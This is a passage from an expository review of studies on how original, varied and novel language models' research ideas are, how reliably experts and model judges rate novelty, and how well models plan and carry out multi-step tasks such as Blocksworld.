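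People had some advantages in this comparison. Each human paper could be matched with any of 1,000 to 5,000 others, whereas a normal set of agent proposals had only 300. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged the sets for two models to the size of the human literature, the scores rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level, so set size alone doesn't explain the gap. Researchers working in 2026 could also read each other's new papers and respond to newly released systems, while the agents' library ended in 2025.

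The score measures agreement with a research community, which may be useful to know but is almost the opposite of historical creativity in Boden's sense. A low score is therefore not evidence of unoriginality. An agent would get an excellent score by predicting exactly what everyone was about to publish, and would get no credit for a brilliant idea that nobody else had. Among the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest. They rated DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals highest, although it matched very few.

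The proposals that matched no human paper are therefore the interesting ones, since they might be overlooked opportunities or bad ideas. Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 human papers without telling them which were which. Half of each group had a counterpart in the other. Each document received two reviews, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

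| | Human papers | Agents' proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, with a counterpart | 50.0 | 39.2 |
| Overall rating, without a counterpart | 49.0 | 37.9 |
| Feasibility, with a counterpart | 74.5 | 66.2 |
| Feasibility, without a counterpart | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected success, with a counterpart | 69.0 | 54.2 |
| Expected success, without a counterpart | 72.4 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. The figures for expected success support this conclusion, because the gap between people and agents widens from 15 points to 26. But reviewers gave the unmatched proposals, which were unlike what people published, nearly the same overall rating as the matched ones.

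Any dislike of AI writing could also have lowered the agents' scores, because reviewers guessed that 86% of the agents' proposals were by AI, compared with 39% of the human papers. Expected success is only a forecast. The review suggests that unmatched proposals are not typically good, but with 48 of them, it can't show how often a good one turns up. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall rating of 75 and took it for a human paper.

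One part of the study is directly relevant to the choice claim. Zhong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write about 1,100 proposals for automated research, matching the number of human papers, and counted the different tasks in each set. The human papers covered 200 tasks. The proposals covered 36 when the agents knew only the name and definition of the field, and 192 when the researchers assigned each agent a topic and let it see other agents' earlier proposals.

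The agents' proposals clustered in a small part of the field when the agents chose freely, and spread out when someone else had made part of the choice. These results compare one model answering the same request about 1,100 times with many research teams with different histories, so they are not a fair test of one model against one person. A single researcher would also repeat herself if asked for 1,100 proposals. The results do describe what would happen if many people gave the same open-ended task to the same model. They also suggest that a foundation could reduce the repetition by giving each of its two hundred charities a different starting topic.

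But wider coverage did not bring the agents' ideas closer to human ones. The agents worked on nearly all of the community's tasks and methods but paired them differently, producing only about half of the human pairings, weighted by how common those were. Their ideas also matched human papers' problems much more often than their approaches. Part of this gap is expected, because approaches are more specific than problems and human papers seldom share them either. In machine learning systems, 28.3% of human papers addressed a problem that matched another human paper's, but only 4.0% had a matching approach.

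### Answers that resemble one another

The studies of research ideas are consistent with broader tests of how varied models' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings. The similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are largely unrelated.

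In 79% of the model-request combinations, the model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page. Consulting several models may therefore add only limited variety, although Liu and colleagues' experiment in the previous section shows that it can still help.

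The numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas normally are. As a reference, Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to different requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two sensible answers to the same question will be far more similar than that because they are about the same thing. They therefore compared pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

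Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it. In the original data, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in the original study, in which Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". In answers from 43 of the original models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. They also found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. The original description was wrong, and the answers appear more repetitive than it suggested. The example is also unusually repetitive, since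 "time" was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a human group might well do the same. Neither study tested this, because neither has a set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but decided not to use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

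Two other studies do include people, and both found more variety in people's answers than in models'. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to a wide range of language models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the answers' structure. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 leading models produced significantly less variety than human writers, and that larger models often produced less than smaller ones from the same family.

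NoveltyBench avoids some of the difficulty with similarity scores by counting distinct answers. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the method groups answers that are effectively equivalent and counts the groups. Ten differently worded proposals for a coffee morning would count as one. Both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier, and neither tested anything as long as a project proposal. But they provide the human comparison that *Artificial Hivemind* lacks, and it is consistent with that paper's findings. The newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested were about as repetitive as the original ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model.

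### Inventing an animal

The main opposing result comes from the task in which people invent a creature from another planet. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen gave it to ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and to 100 crowd workers. Three language models checked ten features of each creature, such as its symmetry, movement and reproduction. A feature earned a point if it differed in kind from the Earth default, so each creature could score from 0 to 10.

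People averaged 1.93. Every model scored higher with the same prompt, from 2.16 for GPT-6 Luna to 6.88 for Ministral 3 14B, a small open model. The models' scores rose sharply when the researchers asked for a creature "as different from any Earth creature as possible".

| | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 1.93 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 | 8.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 9.61 |
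| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 9.82 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 6.88 | 8.74 |
| Average of ten models | 4.10 | 9.33 |

The comparison with people has a serious flaw because longer descriptions have more chances to score. If a description doesn't mention a feature, the judges score that feature as Earth-like. A crowd worker who writes a short paragraph about a six-eyed lizard probably won't explain how its nervous system is organised, and only 5% of the human descriptions earned a point for that feature. Models typically write hundreds of words, with sections on diet, breeding and defence. The workers earned about £6 an hour and took a median of 11 minutes, so they had little reason to elaborate. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that the score mixes originality with elaboration, but they don't report how long the human descriptions were. The models' higher scores could therefore be mostly due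 to length, and the result doesn't show that models are more imaginative than people.

Length is a much less convincing explanation for the effect of asking for difference. Another prompt asked for "full detail", including anything that would help someone understand the organism's biology. It raised the ten models' average from 4.1 to only 5.1, while the request for difference raised it to 9.3. GPT-6 Astra went from 3.07 to 3.36 with the request for detail and to 9.61 with the request for difference. The models evidently could depart from familiar animals but mostly didn't until asked. People might also improve if asked, but the researchers gave them only the plain prompt.

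Small changes in wording also affected the results. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 4.26 to 6.57 when the prompt asked for "an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth" instead of "a creature that lives on an alien planet". The word "creature" may make a model more likely to start from an animal. The charity's brief could have a similar effect, since asking for "an activity for older residents" practically rules out a guarantee fund.

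A creature unlike Earth animals can still be familiar from science fiction, and the models have presumably read a great deal of it. The score also doesn't measure whether different models depart from Earth animals in different ways. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen print two sample creatures, one by GPT-6 Astra and one by Ministral. Both are translucent, glow, and live in the permanent twilight of a planet that always keeps the same side towards its sun. Two examples are weak evidence, but they show how answers can be very unlike Earth animals and still resemble each other.

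Schaeffer and colleagues separate these two effects better in their experiments with metaphors. They tried five prompts that asked for originality in different ways. One told the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. With the most effective prompt, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, among answers that the labelling model could classify. The embeddings also became considerably more spread out. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance. A charity director who asks for something unusual will probably get a less familiar proposal, but it may still be much like the ones that other directors get.

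## Experts' judgements of how novel the ideas are

Counting categories and measuring similarity can show how a set of model proposals differs from a set of human ones, but not whether a specialist would find a particular proposal original. In two studies, specialists judged the originality of ideas that came largely from the same program, and the results seem to conflict. Reviewers in one study rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, while experts in the other traced about a quarter of the model-written documents to earlier papers.

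### Rating ideas without knowing who wrote them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 language technology researchers, most of them doctoral students, to write one research proposal each. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, and the writers of the five best-rated ideas received another $1,000 each. Then 79 reviewers, 24 of whom had also written a proposal, scored the proposals without knowing where they came from.

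The competing proposals came from an agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. The agent searched for papers on a topic, generated thousands of short ideas, discarded near-duplicates and expanded the rest into full proposals. It then ranked the proposals in a tournament that compared two at a time. Reviewers saw 49 of its top-ranked proposals and 49 that Si picked by hand from the same pool. Seventeen proposals were in both groups.

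All the ideas were about prompting, or getting better results from a model by changing its instructions. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as bias or factual accuracy, and the agent supplied a proposal on the same topic, so a preference for fashionable topics could not affect the comparison. People and the agent filled in the same template, from the problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and Si checked that the rewriting had preserved the content of the human ideas. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten human and model proposals apart.

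The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in novelty whether they treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The difference in feasibility was small enough to be due to chance. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to an existing paper to explain why a method was not new, so reviewers were not simply assuming that the ideas were new.

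The gap of 0.8 points is modest compared with the spread of scores within each group, which had a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen novelty score for a model's idea would be higher than one for a human idea about five times in eight.

The human writers also did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The model's proposals were longer, at about 1,190 words compared with 900 for the human ones. The extra detail may have made them look more developed, although reviewers often complained that the model's proposals were vague about how to carry out the method.

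Reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 71.9% for papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. An average over a hundred or more reviews can be fairly precise despite this much disagreement, but a single proposal's score provides very little information.

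Overall scores correlated with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10). *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports that when 43 experts later carried out ideas from both people and language models, many rankings flipped in favour of the human ideas.

### Looking for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to presume that a model-written document copied earlier work, and to find that work. In their guidance, they described the right attitude as "I am suspicious of LLMs being able to generate novel research", told the experts the study's hypothesis, and asked them to concentrate on strong cases.

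The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 with the program from the blind study, on topics that the experts knew well. Four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes them up. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that a significant part of it mixed two or three earlier papers without credit.

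Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the supposed sources' authors. Twelve documents (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5, including seven direct copies. Six more scored 4 or 5, but those scores were unconfirmed because the source authors could not be reached. Including them would bring the share to 36%. Experts called only two of the 50 documents completely original.

Source authors responded to 18 accusations and rejected a third of them, lowering six to a score below 4. This is reassuring, because authors might be quick to see their own work in someone else's proposal. It also shows that the instruction to be suspicious produced a fair number of false alarms.

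One of the confirmed copies, "Semantic Resonance", had already been through the blind study. It proposed estimating how far to trust a model's answer by comparing several lines of reasoning. The original reviewers gave it an average overall score of 6, above the average for either group of model ideas. An expert in the second study matched it part by part to a method published in 2023 by Lin and colleagues, who agreed with the match. The proposal's "resonance graph" was their weighted adjacency matrix, a table that records how strongly items are connected.

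The two instructions can produce opposite impressions because they set different tasks. Reviewers in the blind study spent about half an hour on each proposal, so they would recognise a borrowed method only if they remembered the source or found it in a quick search. Otherwise, they had good reason to call the idea novel. Someone who assumes that a source exists keeps looking and is more inclined to accept a partial match.

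Two panels could easily reach opposite verdicts on the charity's proposal to guarantee lifts to hospital. A panel rating it for originality might find it refreshing, while a panel sure that someone has done it before might discover schemes that pay for a commuter's taxi home when a shared car is unavailable, and call the proposal a copy. The panels would disagree, perhaps only, about how much the change of setting matters.

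An experiment with software supports the view that finding the source is the hard part. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 proposals that disguised existing papers. When they gave a language model both the proposal and its source, it recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When the model had to search for the source itself, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. The program in the blind study used this kind of search to filter out copies and removed only about 1% of proposals. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 disguised proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave it.

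The study's main weakness is that it had no human comparison group. Models wrote all 50 documents, so the 24% figure is not evidence that models copy more than people do. Human proposals might also do badly if they were examined the same way. Some reviewers in the blind study described the human ideas as small changes to known methods. The template also had no section for references, so neither people nor the model had an obvious place to credit a source. A score of 4 could also describe a lot of ordinary research, except that published papers usually cite the methods they combine. A fair test would mix human and model proposals, hide their origin and ask the experts to look for copying in all of them.

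Even without that test, the study corrects the more optimistic reading of the blind comparison. A specialist can give a high novelty score to an idea that closely matches published work, because the specialist may not have seen that work.

### Ideas for everyday products

Members of the public who rated ideas for consumer products reached a similar verdict to the blind reviewers. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven language models to invent features for ten products, such as a backpack and a sofa. Half the ideas had to borrow a property from a randomly assigned source, such as a cactus or a hospital, and the other half had to meet a need that existing products did not. A language model rewrote each idea in a sentence or two without mentioning the source. About ten people from a pool of 1,002 recruited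 online then rated each idea from 1 to 5.

With a random source, human ideas averaged 2.93 for originality, compared with 3.83 for OpenAI's o3 and 3.76 for Claude Sonnet 4. Only Llama 3.3 70B did not reliably outscore people. When the task was to meet a need, the human average dropped to 2.57 and all seven models scored higher. Raters also found the models' ideas more useful and more worthy of investment, but less feasible, than the human ideas.

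The feasibility result partly reflects the originality result, because the two ratings had a correlation of −0.74 across all the ideas. People usually thought surprising ideas would be hard to make, so those who propose safer ideas will tend to get higher marks for feasibility.

With a random source, the most original tenth of human ideas matched the models' top tenth for originality in one analysis and slightly exceeded it in another, but raters found these human ideas much less useful. One of them, a green desk inspired by a pickle that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed, scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. Boden's definition of creativity requires an idea to be valuable as well as new, so originality scores alone aren't enough to distinguish creative ideas from absurd ones.

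Models borrowed how something works more often than how it looks. Given a cactus and a backpack, people suggested a thorny surface to deter thieves, while a model suggested fine spines that collect drinking water from the air. The model's idea sounds cleverer, but raters saw only a short description, and nobody built the backpack or calculated how much water it would collect.

The study also gives a way to estimate how many raters an idea needs. Liu and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into two groups and compared the groups' averages. For originality, the reliability of the full panel's average was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The Spearman–Brown formula relates the reliability R of an average over k raters to the reliability r of a single rater:

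R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the average of ten raters has a reliability of 0.81, a single rater's reliability is about 0.30, and the average of three raters would have a reliability of only 0.56. Each idea in the blind study had two to four reviewers, so if experts disagree about as much as the public does, each idea needed several times as many reviews to be scored reliably.

### Language models as judges of novelty

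Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask another language model to judge novelty. Kargupta and colleagues trained their research agent on novelty scores produced this way. Relying on these judgements is risky because they can depend heavily on how the researcher words the question.

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six models as judges on 154 pairs of ideas. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated conference paper whose reviewers had praised its originality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the other in a single attempt, given only the research area. The researchers assumed that the conference paper's idea was more novel.

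In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was novel. In the other, they asked the same question without mentioning the reviewers. The change altered GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of pairs. Each verdict combined six answers and could be a tie, so some of these changes were not complete reversals. If ties count as half right, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.8% with the first prompt to 45.8% with the second, which is worse than chance. On pairs in which people had written both ideas, it fell only from 85.4% to 78.2%, so a check on human ideas would have missed most of the problem.

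The two prompts differ slightly, in that one has the judge predict other people's opinions and the other has it give its own, but a researcher could reasonably use either to evaluate a new idea generator. When Sternlicht and colleagues used judges to compare two generators, changing the prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A reported gain in novelty could therefore come entirely from the prompt's wording.

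Judges had particular trouble with recombination. The standard prompt warned them not to credit haphazard combinations of known methods. Without this and two related warnings, all six judges became 5 to 13 points less accurate on pairs that included a model's idea, while their accuracy on purely human pairs hardly changed. This is probably because the generated ideas often joined several methods in ways that looked impressive. Showing judges related papers could cause the opposite mistake. In one case, a judge first rated an idea joining two concepts as novel, as human reviewers had. After it was shown papers that each presented one of the concepts, it classed the idea as just a direct combination of existing ingredients.

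A computer science professor also compared 30 of the pairs without knowing who had written which idea. Most were pairs that the best judge had got wrong. The professor preferred the human idea every time and found none of the model's ideas novel. This is one person's opinion, and the comparison differed from the one in 2024. Reviewers then compared a model's selected ideas with proposals that researchers had written in an afternoon, whereas the professor compared a model's first attempts with some of the best papers at a conference. Whether experts find models more original than people depends a great deal on which ideas are compared.

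Another test found that models avoid giving the lowest novelty score. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, introduced RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the ICLR 2022 and 2023 conferences. The conference's reviewers had scored each paper for novelty, and Schopf and Färber converted the scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). They then gave seven models summaries of related work and had them score the ideas. Of the 277 ideas in the test set, 15 had a score of 1 from the reviewers, and no model gave any of those 15 a 1. The models mostly answered 3 or 4.

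GPT-5 did best, with scores that were off by 0.93 points on average. A program that answered 3 every time would have done better, because the human scores were distributed such that it would be off by only 0.86. The models' written explanations were much better than their scores and often made the same arguments as the human reviewers, so a persuasive explanation is poor evidence that the accompanying score is right. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and 15 ideas is a small number, but all seven models showed the same reluctance.

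Human judgements are also an imperfect standard for these tests. In the blind study, reviewers agreed with one another on the ranking of ideas 56.1% of the time, and the best model judge agreed with them 53.3% of the time. Some of a model judge's apparent error may therefore be noise in the human scores.

### From one rating to a model's range

The agent in the blind study first generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic. A program discarded any idea whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with an earlier one, leaving only about 200. The prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them, yet each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas until the total number of distinct ideas levelled off.

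The figure of 200 depends on the similarity threshold, which Si and colleagues chose by inspecting pairs of ideas. Even rare mistakes have a large effect because each idea is compared with many others. If two different ideas had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the comparisons were independent, an idea that differed from 200 others would still be discarded 87% of the time. Nobody asked people for 4,000 ideas on a topic, so we can't conclude from the count that people would have done better. Gupta and Pruthi made a smaller comparison of 100 model proposals and 100 human papers per topic, and found that the proposals' titles were spread about three quarters as widely as the papers' titles.

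Across the seven topics, the agent produced about 28,000 short ideas, of which roughly 1,400 counted as distinct. Reviewers saw none of this repetition, since each group of model proposals in the review contained 49. Their scores therefore don't reflect the quality or variety of the remaining ideas. The researchers also supplied the topics, so the scores don't show what the model would have chosen to work on.

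A rating can show that a particular proposal looks new to people who know the field. That evidence is much stronger with ten raters instead of three, and when someone has searched hard for an earlier version. But as with the two hundred charities and their repair tables, good ratings for single proposals don't show how many different projects a model can offer. To measure that, researchers would have to take unselected answers from the model and from an equal number of people, have the same experts rate them all, and count how many different ideas from each group scored well.

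## Tests of whether a plan works when it is carried out

Reviewers who rate a proposal have to guess what would happen if someone tried it. To test the execution claim, researchers need to have the plan carried out. In puzzles with fixed rules, a program can follow a plan step by step and find exactly where it fails, and the best models now do very well on these puzzles. Two larger trials, in which people spent weeks doing the work themselves, had much less favourable results, but they used older models.

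### Stacking blocks

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, published a set of planning problems that a program can check. Many of them come from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a single hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it. In one problem, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to put orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps:

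1. Lift yellow off orange.
2. Put yellow on the table.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Put orange on red.

The program records where every block is and checks that the rules allow each step. It would reject a plan without the second step, because the hand would still be holding the yellow block when it tried to pick up the orange one. GPT-4's plan for this problem had six steps because it also moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. The plan still obeyed the rules and reached the goal, so it counted as correct.

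A model might solve such a problem by working through the rules or by recalling similar plans from its training text. To tell these apart, Valmeekam and colleagues made versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of the blocks and actions. "Pick up the red block" might become "glorp the thrennick". The rules are otherwise identical, so both versions are equally difficult for a conventional planning program. A model that relies on remembered plans should do much worse with the new names. A smaller drop is harder to interpret, because meaningful names also help a reader keep track of the rules.

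Early results strongly suggested that models relied on recall. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 ordinary problems but only 4.3% of the same problems with misleading names. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, then tested o1-preview, an early model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings as names. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%, even with ordinary names. The researchers also made 100 problems impossible to solve. The model correctly identified 27 as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54.

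Those scores are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks, for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since added results for models from 2026. The table shows how many problems each system solved. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition, had 30 minutes for each problem.

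| | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems when random strings replaced the ordinary names. In its written reasoning, it often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure, so memory may have helped with those. It never recognised the other four, but it solved 134 of those problems with random strings, compared with 141 with ordinary names, so recall can't explain most of its success.

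Other tests of recent models gave similar results. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a difficult Blocksworld set, while two conventional planners solved 22 and 13 within a five-minute limit. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 often found the shortest possible plan, even on problems so complex that it occasionally failed. Occasional failures make a model's plans harder to rely on, because success on one problem doesn't guarantee success on another of the same size.

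The models also do better on some puzzles than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems in a puzzle called Rovers, about half as many as Scorpion Maidu. The models need clusters of specialised chips, while the conventional programs typically need seconds on one processor core. Still, language models can now plan in puzzles whose rules fit in the prompt. The charity's agent has a different difficulty because nobody gives it a complete list of rules for the village hall.

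### Pairing a model with a checker

The best-known form of the older criticism came from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between knowing what a plan usually contains and assembling that knowledge into steps that don't interfere with one another. A model's plan for an event may include a hall, volunteers and transport, yet have the only volunteer with a key driving the minibus at opening time. Kambhampati and colleagues observe that people can easily mistake an abstract plan for an executable one when nobody intends to carry it out, giving "wedding plans" as an example.

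In their remedy, LLM-Modulo, the model writes a candidate plan and a set of checkers looks for faults. If they find any, the model tries again using their feedback, until the checkers accept a plan or someone stops the process. If the checkers never accept an invalid plan, the system never produces one. But it may produce no plan, because the model might never propose a valid one.

Models that solved only a minority of the Blocksworld problems alone did much better in this arrangement. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati mention a score of 82% on a subset of the original problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that external checkers also improved the results of o1, a reasoning model, and guaranteed that every plan it returned was correct.

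Letting the model check its own work was much less successful at the time. Kambhampati's group asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour, then to criticise and revise its answers. This gave worse results than using its first answer, because GPT-4 failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Self-criticism may have become more useful since. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that it can improve plans in Blocksworld, even when the names are disguised. It still can't guarantee a correct plan, because the model can also make mistakes when criticising.

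Even an outside checker's guarantee covers only the facts the checker has. For the charity, a program could check that costs stay within $5,000 and that no volunteer has to be in two places at once, and the caretaker could check the opening hours. If the caretaker forgets that the hall is closed for repairs in week six, the system will approve a plan that can't work. Neither the program nor the caretaker can tell in advance whether any older residents will come.

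### How errors accumulate

A plan can be perfect and still fail because someone makes a mistake while carrying it out. Suppose a project has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the project. If the errors are independent, the probability that all the steps succeed is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Now suppose that the agent or its human helper catches and repairs nine in ten errors before they do any harm. The rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the probability of success becomes

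0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round and ask how long a task can be. If p is the reliability of each step and s is the desired chance of completing the whole task, the longest feasible task has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%. A test with short questions would hardly distinguish two models with those reliabilities, although one of them could complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that this makes progress look slower than it is, which explains their title.

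Real errors are rarely independent, and this can make the 37% figure too low or too high. Several errors may share one cause. For example, an agent that has written down the wrong date for an event will send it to the hall, the caterer and every volunteer. In the extreme case, one project in 100 starts from such a misunderstanding and gets every step wrong, while the other 99 go perfectly. Each step is still right 99% of the time, but 99% of projects succeed rather than 37%.

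Shared causes also make errors harder to catch. If the agent looks up the date again in the same wrong note, it will confirm its own mistake, so an agent that checks itself may repair far fewer than nine in ten errors. A worker who phones the hall has a better chance of noticing the mistake because the hall is a different source. Timing also affects how much repair helps. The charity can correct a wrong biscuit order on the morning of the event, but it can't recover a hall that someone else booked a month ago.

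One error may also make the next more likely. If the error rate rose steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the last, the chance of completing all 100 steps would be 13%.

Sinha and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment that removed the need to plan. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number, and then named one word at a time. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, got every total right through the fifteenth word less than half the time when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

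The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model got the hundredth step wrong. A model trained to continue text plausibly may follow a series of mistakes with another. Larger models stayed more accurate after a long history without errors, but wrong answers in the history still affected them.

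Reasoning before each answer removed this effect in the Qwen models that Sinha and colleagues tested. It also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one go. To measure this, they increased the number of words in a single request and looked for the longest sum each model got right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 steps.

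Such a low error rate makes it implausible that accumulating errors must cause language models to fail at long tasks. But adding numbers from a list is about as simple as a long task can be. The model never has to choose between actions or interpret an ambiguous reply, and it could add up parts of the list separately. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

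### Acting without looking

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, wrote 50 planning tasks in ordinary language and checked every action the agents chose against a formal model that the agents couldn't see. In one version, a language model submitted a complete plan. In the other, an agent acted one step at a time and could ask about the current situation at any time. Any forbidden action ended the attempt.

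The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks with a written plan, but no agent acting step by step solved more than 40%. This is surprising because acting should be at least as easy, since the agent could request the full description, write a plan as before, and then carry it out. The step limit also allowed it to check the situation before every action of the shortest plan. Agents took most of their actions without checking, and most of the failed attempts ended with a forbidden action.

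Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. An agent with an open-ended task needs to be able to tell when something can't be done. If the charity's project has to finish in eight weeks but depends on a permit that takes twelve, the agent has to realise in the first week that it can't meet the deadline.

The researchers tested four models, at least one of which, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and old by October 2026. Success varied more between models than between prompting methods, so a stronger model might well close much of the gap. The test also ends an attempt after a single forbidden action, which is stricter than the rules in most offices. A hall's booking system, for example, normally rejects an impossible date and lets the user try another.

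Keeping track of a changing situation remains difficult for some stronger models too. On one task in *PetriBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about systems whose state changes step by step, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.5% on the easiest problems to 69.0% on the hardest.

### Researchers who carried out the ideas

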